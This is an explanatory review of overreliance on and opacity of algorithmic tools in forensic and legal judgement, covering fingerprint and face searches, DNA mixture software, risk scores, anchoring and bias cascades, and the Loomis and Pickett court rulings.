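# Overreliance and opacity in algorithm-supported legal and forensic judgement

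## The tools, their users and the meaning of overreliance

Police officers, forensic examiners, judges and lawyers now consult a computer's output when making many decisions. This output may be a list of fingerprints that resemble one from a burgled house, a row of faces, a statistic about a DNA sample, a score for the chance that a defendant will miss a court date, or a draft from a language model. In nearly all of these settings, a person still decides and is supposed to catch the computer's mistakes.

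Overreliance means giving a machine's output more weight than its reliability and its independence from the other evidence justify. Suppose a face search picks a man out of a database because he resembles the robber on a security video, and an eyewitness then picks the same man out of a line-up. A single chance resemblance could have produced both results, so they may be less independent than they look. Opacity means that a tool's users, and the people whose cases it affects, cannot find out how it reached its output. This makes overreliance harder to detect, because someone who cannot see where a score came from has little to check it against.

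### Five kinds of tool

Vendors began to sell Automated Fingerprint Identification Systems (AFIS) in the mid-1980s to replace slow searches through card files. *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment* (Gibb and Riemen, 2023) describes the usual sequence. An examiner checks that a mark from a crime scene is clear enough to search, uploads it and turns it upright. The examiner, the software or both then encode the mark by recording the points where its ridges end or fork. The system compares the relative positions of these points with those in the prints in its database and returns a candidate list, a ranked set of possible matches. Each candidate has a similarity score, which measures how closely it resembles the mark. The examiner typically compares the top 10 to 20 candidates with the mark and decides whether any of them came from the same skin.

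Despite their name, automated fingerprint identification systems (AFIS) do not identify anybody. Cole and Sola (2025), in *First impressions matter*, call them search aids, liken them to internet search engines, and note that no vendor has ever claimed that its AFIS can determine who left a partial print at a crime scene. *Likelihood ratio data to report the validation of a forensic fingerprint evaluation* points out that vendors develop the scores mainly to select candidates, not to measure the strength of the evidence. A high score therefore does not show how many other people's fingers would score as high.

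A face recognition search works in a similar way. The investigator submits a probe image, often a still from a security camera, and the system returns candidate photographs. Many systems also give a score for each candidate and biographical details such as a criminal record. According to *FBI Face Recognition Technology* (2016), a report by the US Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), users of the FBI's system could ask for between 2 and 50 candidates. A list of 50 contained the right person 86 per cent of the time, and the FBI had not tested shorter lists. The technology has become more accurate since then, and the databases vary a great deal. New York police compare probe images with arrest and parole photographs under the NYPD's *Facial Recognition* (2026) policy, whereas commercial services let investigators search billions of pictures, according to GAO.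 The searches can be very useful. In one case described in a British government guide, *Police use of facial recognition* (2025), police matched footage of an attacker to a custody photograph that was 14 years old and arrested him within 48 hours.

The US Department of Justice advises police to treat the candidates from a face recognition search only as investigative leads, never as the sole basis for an identification or for probable cause (the ground that American law requires for an arrest). It also tells them to review the top candidates manually before focusing on one. The reviewers are often not specialists. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025) cites a government report which found that only 5 per cent of the FBI agents who used face recognition had completed formal training.

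Software for DNA mixtures puts a number on a comparison that an analyst has set up. When a sample holds plenty of DNA from one or two people, Cole and Sola explain, the profile amounts to strings of whole numbers, and the analyst can estimate its rarity by fairly simple multiplication. A swab from a door handle may hold traces from four people, whose signals overlap or partly fail to appear. Probabilistic genotyping software takes these signals, the suspect's profile and the number of contributors that the analyst assumes. It works through the combinations of genetic types that could have produced the signals, weights each by how well it fits, and returns a likelihood ratio:

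LR = P(findings, if the suspect contributed) ÷ P(findings, if an unknown person contributed instead)

A ratio of 1,000 means that the findings are 1,000 times more probable if the suspect contributed than if a stranger did. It does not mean that the odds he contributed are 1,000 to 1, because those odds also depend on the other evidence. If the other evidence puts them at 1 to 10,000, a ratio of 1,000 raises them to 1 to 10. The analyst reports the ratio, and a judge or jury weighs it with the other evidence. Hefetz (2025), in *Evaluating bias in forensic evidence*, credits these methods with making the interpretation of mixtures more reliable and objective, though the analyst's assumption about the number of contributors can still change the ratio.

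A risk assessment instrument is a formula that turns facts about a person into a score for a future event, such as missing court or a new arrest. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, review the research on these instruments and find that most use older statistical methods rather than machine learning. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) uses nine factors. Its designers appear to have estimated the weights by logistic regression, a standard technique for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, and rounded them to whole numbers to make scoring easy. Equivant's COMPAS sorts people into low, medium and high risk. The company publishes little about the formula, but researchers who tried to reconstruct it found something close to a weighted sum. Most inputs to these instruments are plain facts such as age, pending charges and criminal history. A judge or parole board sees the result and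 decides on bail, sentence or release.

Somebody also has to choose where "high risk" begins, and statistics cannot settle that choice. A cut-off at a 20 per cent chance of rearrest labels many more people who would never have offended again as high risk than a cut-off at 45 per cent. The scores are also not very accurate. Researchers often measure their accuracy by the area under the curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen person who went on to offend had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. For six pretrial instruments, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report values between 0.64 and 0.73. A judge who treats such a score as close to certain overrelies on it, even if the prediction turns out to be right.

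Large language models take a written request, often with documents attached, and produce text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. In legal work they can summarise files, retrieve information and draft documents. Their output is finished prose, usually without the scores or ranked alternatives that the other tools give. A lawyer has to check it against the statutes, precedents and case file before signing it.

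### Automation bias and related errors

According to *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review*, research on how people handle automated advice began in aviation and later extended to medicine, the military and bail decisions. Its central concept is automation bias, which means relying on a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. *Michael is better than Mehmet* (Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, 2024), a study of hiring, quotes an older definition in which the output becomes a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing".

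Overreliance leads to two kinds of error. A person makes a commission error by following wrong output, as when an examiner declares a match with a highly ranked AFIS candidate although the visible ridge details disagree. A person makes an omission error by missing something because the machine missed it. An AFIS search can fail to find someone whose prints are in the database, for instance because damaged skin spoiled the prints on file. Examiners who know this encode the mark differently and search again, but an examiner who takes the first empty result as proof that the person is not on file makes an omission error.

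In *Automation bias*, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011) use the term more loosely, for any tendency to overrely on automation. The two ideas are worth keeping apart because a judge can overrely on a risk score without having stopped checking. She may read the whole file carefully and still give a middling score too much weight.

Algorithm aversion is the opposite of overreliance: giving a machine's output less weight than its reliability warrants. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) describes it as a preference for human judgement that can persist even when the evidence clearly shows that the algorithm is more accurate. Many fingerprint examiners, for example, have been sceptical of or hostile to statistical tools that would attach a likelihood ratio to their comparisons. However, the fact that a tool goes unused is only weak evidence of aversion. The experts whom Cole and Sola interviewed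 pointed to practical obstacles, such as missing software and technical support, and one British developer closed before its product came into use.

People can also follow a machine's advice mainly when it fits what they already believe, such as a stereotype. Researchers call this selective adherence. A judge shows it if she accepts a high risk score for a defendant from a group she thinks is dangerous but dismisses the same score for someone else. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that in Virginia, where courts consult a risk score at sentencing, race predicted how judges departed from the advice, with longer sentences for black defendants. That pattern fits selective adherence, although researchers cannot tell from sentencing records what the judges believed.

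Contextual bias comes instead from case information that influences an examiner but is irrelevant to the comparison. In an early experiment that Stewart and Kukucka describe, fingerprint examiners looked again at prints they had judged before, this time believing that the suspect had confessed or had a verified alibi. They changed 17 per cent of their earlier judgements. A face recognition display that shows a candidate's criminal record next to the system's score can expose its user to both influences.

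### Agreement is not reliance

Researchers and courts can easily count how often the human decision matches the machine's recommendation (the agreement rate) and how often it departs from it (the override rate). Neither rate measures reliance, because the person might have made the same decision without the recommendation.

A judge can agree with an instrument without relying on it. If an instrument recommends release for 80 of 100 defendants and detention for 20, a judge who never sees the recommendations might release 75 of the 80 and detain 10 of the 20, agreeing with it in 85 cases. If she saw the recommendations and agreed in 88 cases, the instrument would have raised agreement by only three percentage points, though a critic could mistake the 88 per cent for deference. With M for the recommendation, D₀ for the decision without it and D₁ for the decision with it, the agreement rate is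 P(D₁ = M), while the effect on agreement is P(D₁ = M) − P(D₀ = M). Nobody can observe both D₀ and D₁ for the same judge meeting the same case afresh, so researchers need a comparison group.

Judges who often override a tool's recommendations may still be influenced by them. Suppose a judge would have set bail at $500, but sees a recommendation of $5,000 and settles on $2,000. The judge has overridden the recommendation, but seeing it has still raised the bail by $1,500. This is anchoring, the pull of an early number on a later estimate.

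Influence can also be beneficial. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* compared participants who received computer alerts with a control group that received none. Correct alerts reduced prescribing errors by 58.8 per cent, while incorrect ones, including failures to warn, increased them by 86.6 per cent. A study of overreliance therefore has to include cases in which the machine is wrong.

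Confidence scores can bias people's judgement without changing their final decisions. Stewart and Kukucka showed volunteers three candidate faces with randomly assigned confidence scores. The volunteers rated the face with the highest score as most like the perpetrator, but when they had to name the perpetrator, they chose the three faces about equally often. Recording only the final choices would have missed the scores' effect on the ratings.

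A correct outcome does not show that the process behind it was sound. An examiner might hear that the suspect has confessed, see a correspondence in a smudged print that she would otherwise have called inconclusive, and declare a match. If the suspect is guilty, she is right. But the court will treat the confession and the fingerprint as independent evidence, when the match rests partly on the confession. If the confession turns out to be false, the match also loses much of its value, and the court may never learn that the confession influenced the examiner.

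### Deference in experiments, disagreement in court

Studies have found different degrees of reliance on algorithms. In a covert study of AFIS, fingerprint examiners more often declared a match with whichever print was at the top of the list, even though the researchers had shuffled the order. American judges seem to behave differently. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that judges often override risk scores, and conclude that the scores have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions and that the evidence does not suggest over-reliance. Laboratory results also vary. In one experiment on bail, participants changed their predictions in only 7 per cent of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice.

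The tasks may explain some of this. An examiner with two prints has one question to answer, while a judge weighs matters that no instrument records, such as remorse, and aims such as punishment and deterrence, so she may override a score she thinks perfectly accurate. The evidence for the reassuring conclusion about judges is also limited. It comes from a few instruments, nearly all American, and relies heavily on one randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, which found no significant difference in error rates between decisions with and without the PSA. Such an average could conceal some judges who rely on the score too much and others who rely on it too little.

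In an experiment, researchers can make the machine wrong on purpose and compare people who saw its output with people who did not. This is the clearest way to show that the output changed people's judgements. But many participants are online volunteers with little at stake, and they read a tidy summary, whereas a judge has police reports, victim statements and the defendant in person. Field studies capture real decisions, but unless the tool is assigned to cases at random, researchers have to infer what the judge would have done without it. They also never learn whether a jailed defendant would have offended if free.

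Interviews are better at showing how people understand a tool and fit it into their work. In Snow's *From Satisficing to Artificing*, public officials most often described combining a tool's output with their own judgement. Some ignored the tool, and deference was rare. But people can report only the influences they notice, and bias tends to go unnoticed, so interviews may well undercount deference.

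Case reports can trace how a particular error came about. In 2004 three FBI examiners wrongly matched a print from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer whose print was among 20 candidates that the FBI's AFIS had returned. Hefetz attributes the error to a poor mark, to reliance on the list without a fully independent re-examination, and to gaps in the FBI's procedures. Because the error had several causes, nobody can say how much the list contributed. Wrong matches that nobody contradicts don't lead to case reports, and this one came to light only because Spanish police identified another man.

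## Theory: how a machine's output can distort a judgement

Before anyone can say that a judge gave a machine's output too much weight, they need a standard for the right weight. Probability theory supplies one in Bayes' rule:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds that a hypothesis is true before the new evidence arrives, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. If a tool's output is equally likely whether the hypothesis is true or false, the output has a likelihood ratio of 1 and a rational judge ignores it.

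The right weight also depends on what the judge already knows. If she has evidence A when the tool's output B arrives, the ratio she needs is

P(B, given A, if the hypothesis is true) ÷ P(B, given A, if it is false)

This can be much smaller than the ratio for B alone. Most risk assessment instruments count past convictions, for example. If a judge raises her estimate of the risk because of a defendant's long record, and raises it again because of a score that reflects the same record, she has used the convictions twice.

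A general reliability figure may not fit the case in hand. *Profiling vs. Case-specific Evidence* (2026) gives an example in which 1 per cent of the population has a prior conviction, compared with 74 per cent of burglars. A prior conviction then has a likelihood ratio of 74 for the claim that someone committed a burglary of some kind. But if only 40 per cent of those who commit burglaries like the one under investigation have a prior conviction, the ratio falls to 40. An investigator who does not know which kind of burglary it is cannot say which ratio applies. Police face a similar problem when they apply a face matcher's accuracy on passport photographs to a dim still from a security camera.

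### Base rates and double counting

Suppose that police search for a robber's face in a database of 10 million faces, and that the system wrongly matches one comparison in a million. Each search will then produce about 10 false candidates. Suppose also that the robber is in the database in half of all searches, and that the system finds him in 90 per cent of those. The average search then returns 0.45 true candidates (0.5 × 0.9) and about 10 false ones, so about 4 per cent of the returned candidates are the robber.

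Bayes' rule gives the same answer. Before the search, the odds that any particular person in the database is the robber are about 1 to 20 million. A match is very strong evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 900,000 (0.9 divided by one in a million), but the initial odds are tiny. If the database held only 10,000 people and was just as likely to include the robber, about 98 per cent of the candidates would be him. An officer looking at a single candidate on a screen would see no difference between the two situations.

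Double counting is a separate mistake, in which a court treats two reports as independent when one merely repeats the other. For example, the other evidence against a suspect might give odds of 1 to 1,000, and a tool and then an examiner might each report a match with a likelihood ratio of 100. The court hears the same two reports whether or not the examiner worked independently. If she did, the odds become 1/1,000 × 100 × 100, or 10 to 1, a probability of about 91 per cent. If she merely echoed the tool, she would have said the same about an innocent person it had picked, so her report adds nothing and the odds are 1 to 10, a probability of about 9 per cent.

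Even occasional echoing greatly reduces the value of the examiner's match as evidence. Suppose the examiner, working alone, declares a match for 90 per cent of true sources and 0.9 per cent of other people, which gives the likelihood ratio of 100. If she adopts the tool's match without checking in one case out of ten, then among the people the tool picked, she will declare a match for 91 per cent of the true sources and about 11 per cent of the others. Her likelihood ratio falls from 100 to about 8, and the probability that the suspect is the source falls from 91 to about 46 per cent.

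*The Epistemic Value of Novel Predictive Success in Scientific and Criminal Investigations* (2025) also argues, in general terms, that contextual bias changes how probable a report is under each hypothesis, usually in favour of what the observer expected, and that this can lower the report's value as evidence. It cites Thompson (2023), who used a network of linked probabilities to show how such bias can weaken the evidence against a defendant.

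### Reduced attention and checking

People have limited attention, and a machine that usually works gives them a reason to direct it elsewhere. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews experiments on complacency, which means monitoring an automated system too little. The review found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and their manual work competes with the automated task for attention. A fingerprint examiner with a backlog works under similar conditions.

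Checking less can even seem sensible to the person doing it. If a tool is wrong once in 200 cases and a proper check takes ten minutes, she will spend more than 33 hours on checks for every error she finds. The way a tool presents its output may add to the problem, as Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach suggest that a single summary score can encourage people to process the underlying information superficially. In their hiring experiment with 260 participants, about 60 per cent of those who received biased recommendations did not notice the bias when asked. But as a group, those who received biased recommendations changed the scores more often than the participants who received unbiased ones, so people can partly correct a bias that many of them fail to identify.

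A person's reliance on a tool may also change with experience. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, model a judge who has some probability of following a recommendation when she would otherwise have decided differently. In their models, this probability can rise as she sees recommendations in a larger share of her cases. It can fall if the tool labels more people high risk than she has the capacity to act on, or if she sees it make mistakes. Raji and Liu drew these assumptions from psychology and economics and did not measure the effects in judges. If the assumption about exposure is right, the randomised trial in Dane County may give a wrong estimate of the effect of using the PSA in every case, because the judge in the trial saw the score in only half of her cases.

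The assumption about mistakes is less comforting for courts than it sounds, because a judge can lose trust in a bad tool only if she finds out that it was wrong. *Biased and Biasing* (Dror, 2025) contrasts aviation and medicine, where errors can come to light when aircraft crash or patients die, with the legal system, where nobody knows how many innocent people courts convict. A fingerprint examiner may therefore keep trusting a faulty tool for years because she never learns of its mistakes.

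### Anchoring

*Playing dice with criminal sentences* (Englich, Mussweiler and Strack, 2006) provides the best-known evidence on anchoring in law. In its experiments, German legal professionals sentenced a fictitious woman who had stolen from a supermarket for the twelfth time. *Blind or Biased?* (Englich, 2006) describes the experiments. In one, judges and prosecutors with an average of 13 years' experience read the case file and the relevant law. They then saw a prosecutor's demand for either three or nine months on probation and were told that the number was random. They said whether it was too low, too high or just right, and chose a sentence. Those who had seen the higher number gave higher sentences.

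Some participants might not have believed that the number was random, so in the next experiment the researchers had junior lawyers set the demand themselves by throwing dice. The dice were loaded to add up to three or nine. Again, the lawyers who threw a nine gave higher sentences than those who threw a three, although 79 per cent of all participants said the number was not relevant to their decision.

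Dice make a clean test because a random number has a likelihood ratio of 1, so any effect it has on the sentence is bias. A real risk score contains some information and deserves some weight, so it is harder to say how much effect is too much. The bias can also be large. *Anchoring effect*, by Mussweiler, Englich and Strack, describes a study in which a computer science student played the prosecutor and demanded either 12 or 34 months. Judges who considered the higher demand gave sentences almost 8 months longer for the same crime, which is more than a third of the 22-month difference between the demands.

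Englich favours the explanation that people test an anchor by looking for reasons it might be right. A judge who asks whether nine months is too high thinks of facts that would justify nine months, and those facts are then easier to recall when she chooses a sentence. To test this, participants threw the dice and then sorted words on a screen as incriminating or exculpatory. Those who had thrown the high number sorted the incriminating words much faster than those who had thrown the low one. On this account, reading the whole file does not protect a judge, because the anchor affects which parts of it come to mind.

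An opposing lawyer did not cancel the effect either. In a rape case, defence lawyers recommended longer sentences for their own client when the prosecutor demanded 34 months than when the prosecutor demanded 12, and none of them reported trying to adapt to the prosecutor. Experienced judges were as susceptible as inexperienced ones, but they were more confident.

Anchoring is well established outside the courtroom too. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* pooled 1,280 comparisons of high and low anchors and found an average difference of about 0.8 standard deviations. The effect stayed large after a correction for journals' tendency to publish positive results, but it was smaller or absent when people merely happened to see a number. In legal decisions, the effects are somewhat weaker in criminal than in civil proceedings, according to *anchoring effects might have undesirable consequences*,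 Palo Alto University's summary of a review by Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues.

These findings do not apply to every machine. In the sentencing experiments, participants saw a demand in months, the same unit as the sentence, and were asked to compare the two. A tool that recommends a bail amount creates a similar situation, especially if the judge has to record whether she agrees. A judge must first translate a risk score of 4 out of 6 into a decision, so there is less reason to expect the same effect.

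### Expectation and perception

Expectations can also change what a person sees before she starts to weigh it. Spellman and Quigley-McBride (2023) explain in *Reasoning about Forensic Science Evidence* that people combine what is in front of them with what they already know, so automatically that they rarely notice. In an experiment they describe, some participants earned rewards for spotting numbers and others for spotting letters. Both groups responded to a figure that could pass for either.

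A smudged fingerprint leaves similar room for interpretation. If the examiner has already studied a clear print from the suspect, she knows where its ridges end and fork and may look for the same points in the smudge. Dror calls this circular reasoning, because the suspect's print guides her reading of the smudge, which is supposed to test whether he left it. A DNA analyst who knows the suspect's profile can likewise interpret an unclear mixture so that the profile fits. A search system supplies a reference print or face along with the suggestion that it is a good match.

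Ranking may itself create expectations. Dror and Wertheim (2011), in *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability*, point out that people tend to favour the first option they see even when the order is random. An examiner has better reason to favour the first print in an AFIS list, because the system ranked it as the most similar. According to Dror, people are also more likely to miss things they rarely encounter. An examiner who has seldom found a match near the bottom of a list may therefore overlook one there.

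Forensic research supports the general claim about expectations, though most of it concerns information from people rather than machines. Fingerprint examiners changed some of their judgements when told of a confession or an alibi. *Healthcare serial killer or coincidence?* (2022) lists similar findings for handwriting and other documents, bite marks, bloodstains, skeletal remains and DNA.

### Diffused responsibility

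When several people or systems share a task, each person may check less carefully because they expect the others to catch mistakes. A detective might pass on a weak face match because an examiner will review it, while the examiner assumes the detective has other evidence. Suppose two careful reviewers would each catch 90 per cent of errors. Together, working independently, they would miss only 1 per cent. If each checks less carefully because of the other and catches only 60 per cent, they miss 16 per cent, which is more than the 10 per cent one careful reviewer would miss alone.

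Machines further complicate the division of work. Dror and Wertheim describe arrangements ranging from a computer that simply stores information to a breath-alcohol device that produces a result with little human intervention. Fingerprint examiners are formally responsible for their identifications even when AFIS suggested them, but an examiner can sign a conclusion and still feel that the system did most of the work. There is less evidence for this mechanism than for anchoring or expectation. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, for instance, mention the surrender of responsibility to machines as a danger rather than a finding.

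### Why ambiguous evidence is most exposed

A biased judgement does not always change the decision. Suppose an examiner declares a match when the ridge detail seems at least 10,000 times more probable if the suspect left the mark than if someone else did. A high AFIS ranking makes the evidence look ten times stronger to her than it is. If the true ratio is 10, she sees 100 and still does not declare a match. If it is 10 million, she would have declared a match anyway. Her decision changes only when the true ratio lies between 1,000 and 10,000.

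Dror and Wertheim used only marks of medium and low quality in their AFIS experiment because a test with clear prints could show no effect on decisions even if the examiners' judgement was biased throughout. For the same reason, bias can be rare in routine casework and still matter a great deal in disputed cases, which more often involve poor evidence. Dror also argues that very strong contextual information can override a conclusion already reached from the evidence, so even clear evidence may not always protect against bias.

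Large databases bring more cases close to the threshold. A search through millions of prints is good at finding the true source, but also at finding strangers whose prints look remarkably similar. Dror and Wertheim say that examiners therefore need a new threshold for how much similarity is enough, and have to set it by intuition. In the face search example, going from 10,000 people to 10 million multiplies the expected number of false candidates by 1,000, so a match needs a likelihood ratio 1,000 times higher to leave the same probability of error. An examiner who keeps her old threshold will make more false matches even if her eyesight and skill haven't changed.

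### Bias cascade and bias snowball

Legal systems rely on several people to catch each other's mistakes. If police, a laboratory and prosecutors each fail to notice one false accusation in ten, and their failures are independent, only one in 1,000 gets past all of them. If whatever misleads the police also misleads the others, one in ten gets through. Dror compares these safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, an image from accident research. An error gets through only when the holes in the slices line up, which can happen when the people checking share information.

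Dror calls it a bias cascade when the same biasing information reaches several parts of the system. A crime scene investigator might learn that a suspect has a criminal record, let it influence which samples she collects, and then tell the fingerprint examiner about it. He cites a finding that fingerprint examiners receive information about a suspect's criminal history more than 40 per cent of the time.

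In a bias snowball, people who have been influenced add their own conclusions to what they pass on. Dror gives the example of a DNA analyst who knows that an eyewitness identified the suspect, which affects how the analyst reads an ambiguous mixture. A fingerprint examiner then hears about both the eyewitness and the DNA result. The court receives three pieces of evidence that look separate, although the eyewitness's identification has influenced the other two. A face search result could easily have the same effect as the eyewitness. The influence can also be circular, as when prosecutors ask an expert to reconsider or reword a report.

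Jurors cannot easily undo this. Spellman and Quigley-McBride observe that jurors who reject a confession as false will still take it into account indirectly if it influenced the fingerprint examiner. A second examiner may not help if she knows what the first one decided. Dror describes a 2024 Oregon ruling that barred the state from telling jurors that another firearms examiner had verified a conclusion, because the verifier had known the original result.

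Experiments support the individual links in this account, but the size of the whole effect is unknown. Dror notes that researchers have mostly studied each part of the legal system separately. Sharing information can also correct errors, since detectives who learn that the DNA excludes their suspect have good reason to look for someone else. The harm comes when people who should give an independent opinion receive information they do not need for it.

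### When deference is rational

One objection to this concern is that the machine may be more accurate than the person. Suppose that a tool gives the right yes-or-no answer in 95 per cent of cases and an examiner working alone does so in 85 per cent. She will be right more often if she always adopts the tool's answer. Overriding it in some type of case improves her accuracy only if the tool is wrong in more than half of the cases she overrides. Few people can pick out a 95 per cent accurate tool's mistakes that well without information the tool lacks. On this argument, much of what looks like overreliance is sensible, and algorithm aversion is the worse error.

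The argument is correct about average accuracy, but a court usually also wants the examiner to provide an independent second opinion. If the examiner and the tool make their mistakes independently, they will agree in 81.5 per cent of cases, and their shared answer will be wrong less than 1 per cent of the time. They will disagree in the other 18.5 per cent, and the court will know to look more closely at those cases. If the examiner always defers, they never disagree, and 5 per cent of the shared answers are wrong. She has become more accurate, but a court that believes it has two independent opinions will underestimate the chance of error more than fivefold. Real examiners and tools probably struggle with some of the same poor images, so a second opinion will help less than these figures suggest, though it loses all its value only when one of them copies the other.

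An examiner could tell the court that she relied on the tool. The court could then treat the two reports as one piece of evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 100 instead of 10,000 in the earlier example. This would fix the double counting, but nobody would have checked the tool's answer in that case. It would be better for the examiner to defer to the tool where it is reliable and focus her checking where it tends to fail. She has to know where that is, and even a good overall accuracy figure does not show it. There is a separate dispute about whether such a figure can justify trust in a tool that nobody can inspect.

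## Opacity: what is hidden and how it hinders checking

People may be unable to see how a tool works for several reasons, and the remedy depends on the reason. The sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three: a company or government may keep the system secret, its users may lack the technical knowledge to understand it even with full documentation, or it may be so complex that its own designers cannot follow how a particular input led to its output. In criminal cases, there is a fourth reason, because a defendant may not know that anyone used a tool. If police find a suspect through a face search and the case file mentions only the eyewitness who later picked him out, his lawyer has no reason to ask about the search.

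A court order can end secrecy, and an expert can make up for a lawyer's lack of technical knowledge, but neither helps much when a model is too complex for anyone to follow.

A tool can be opaque in one of these ways but not others. The COMPAS formula is secret, but it is apparently so simple that a clerk with the weights could probably work out a score by hand. The Public Safety Assessment is just as simple, and its factors and weights are public. Models that are hard to follow even after publication appear to be rare in this field. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found one risk tool in use that relies on advanced machine learning, a random forest at Pennsylvania's parole board. A random forest combines the predictions of many decision trees, each a branching series of questions about the person.

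Secrecy also makes disputes about basic facts harder to resolve. Hefetz lists race among the factors that COMPAS uses, while Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write that risk assessment instruments do not use race as a predictor. If the COMPAS formula were published, anyone could check whether it includes race.

Even a fully public formula doesn't show how its output was used. Busuioc (2020) points out in *Accountable Artificial Intelligence* that when a person decides with a machine's help, outsiders need to know both how the machine reached its output and how that output affected the decision. A defence lawyer can recalculate a Public Safety Assessment score and still not know how much it influenced the judge.

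### State v. Loomis

The best-known American ruling on a secret formula in sentencing is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, from July 2016. Prosecutors said Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The plea agreement still allowed the judge to take the other charges into account.

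The judge received a presentence report with a COMPAS assessment attached. The assessment's bar chart rated Loomis's risk of pretrial, general and violent reoffending from one to ten, and he scored high on all three. The report warned that the scores were not intended to determine whether an offender goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. The judge nevertheless cited them, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history, when ruling out probation. The judge sentenced Loomis to six years in prison, according to the ABA Journal's *Judges can consider predictive data on risk of reoffending in limited circumstances*.

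Loomis argued that the use of his COMPAS score at sentencing violated his right to due process in three ways. He could not check the score's accuracy, because the company behind COMPAS treated the formula as a trade secret. The score described a group of similar people, although he had a right to an individual sentence. It also took his gender into account. An expert witness for the defence said that the judge did not know whether COMPAS had compared Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California.

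The Supreme Court rejected all three arguments and upheld the sentence. For his argument about secrecy, Loomis relied on earlier cases in which defendants had not seen all the information before the judge. The court replied that he had seen the same assessment as the judge, including 21 questions and answers about his record, and could have challenged any wrong answer. It held that a score based on group data could be one factor among several, as long as it did not determine the sentence. It also held that using gender made the scores more accurate, and that Loomis had not proved that the judge relied on gender.

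The answer on secrecy is only partly convincing. If the form had listed 12 previous arrests when Loomis had only 10, he could have pointed out the error. But he could not have argued that the formula gave old arrests too much weight, because he did not know how much weight it gave them. The parties also disagreed about how COMPAS used gender. Loomis said it treated gender as a cause of crime, while the prosecution said it only compared men with men and women with women. The court approved the use of gender without finding out which was true.

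The court did restrict what judges may do with the scores. They may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe a sentence to give, or as the deciding factor in whether someone can live safely under supervision in the community. They must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence. And every presentence report with a COMPAS assessment must warn the judge that:

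- the company has used its trade secret to avoid disclosing how it weighs the factors or calculates the scores;
- the scores can identify groups of high-risk offenders, but not a particular high-risk individual;
- some studies have raised the question of whether COMPAS disproportionately classifies minority offenders as high risk;
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, nobody has yet completed a validation study for Wisconsin, and such tools need constant monitoring as populations change;
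- its developers intended it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

These warnings give a judge reasons to doubt the score but no guidance on how much to discount it. Researchers have since tested similar warnings in an experiment.

One justice wrote separately to stress that judges may consider COMPAS but may not rely on it. That distinction is hard to enforce. The sentencing judge later said that the sentence would have been exactly the same without COMPAS, which had only reinforced the other factors. The Supreme Court accepted this, although no judge can be sure of it. Reinforcement can also do harm, because the scores depend largely on criminal history, which the judge had already counted against Loomis. Without the formula, nobody could work out how much of a high score was new information.

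Justice Shirley Abrahamson, in her separate opinion in *State v. Eric L. Loomis*, called the justices' own trouble understanding COMPAS a significant problem. She wrote that the court had repeatedly asked both sides how the tool worked and had received few answers. The court had also refused, over her dissent, to let the company that developed COMPAS file a brief. She would have required judges to discuss the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record whenever they considered it.

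### The fight over DNA software

In *Loomis*, the defendant at least had a list of answers to check. A defendant has even less to check when the evidence is a likelihood ratio for a DNA mixture, because nobody can recalculate it by hand. Defence lawyers have therefore asked for the source code of the program that calculates the ratio, meaning its human-readable instructions.

The leading decision in their favour is *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), from the Appellate Division of the New Jersey Superior Court. In 2017 two men fired into a crowd in Jersey City, killing one person and wounding a ten-year-old girl. Police arrested Pickett and another man nearby and found a revolver and a ski mask along Pickett's escape route. Traditional analysis identified Pickett as the main source of DNA in two specimens from the mask, but the swabs from the guns were too poor for that method.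 Prosecutors sent the data to Cybergenetics, whose program TrueAllele also linked Pickett to the revolver but did not link the other man to any of the samples.

New Jersey courts had not yet accepted TrueAllele, so the trial judge held a hearing on its reliability. Pickett's lawyers asked for the code. Cybergenetics offered to let their expert read it on a company computer, under supervision and on video. He would have to take notes only by hand and accept an automatic penalty of $1,000,000 for any breach. The company later relaxed some of these terms. The expert objected that he could not run the program or properly document what he found.

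Mark Perlin, a co-founder of Cybergenetics, argued that the code was irrelevant to the case. He said it had about 170,000 lines, which would take someone reading ten lines an hour eight and a half years to finish. The code's length also helps the defence's case, because an expert needs to search and run that much code rather than copy parts of it by hand.

The trial judge refused access, but the appeal court reversed. It held that when prosecutors rely on novel software of this kind, a defendant who shows a specific need can have the code, test records, bug reports and change logs. A protective order would stop the defence from passing them on. The court noted that Perlin and his employees had written most of the studies supporting TrueAllele, and that none of the material directly addressed whether the code correctly carried out the intended method.

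The court also pointed to two other programs. One of them, New York City's Forensic Statistical Tool, had passed validation studies before outsiders read its code and found that it sometimes left parts of the DNA profile out of its calculation without alerting the user. According to the court, this overstated the likelihood of guilt, and the city has since stopped using the program.

The other example, STRmix, is less clear. Early in the opinion, the judges wrote that analysts discovered errors after STRmix had to reveal its code, but much later in the same opinion they conceded that testing had found the errors first. Within two weeks, STRmix (2021) complained that several briefs in the case had misdescribed its software. STRmix has a commercial interest in the matter, but the court's own concession about how the errors were found supports the case for testing.

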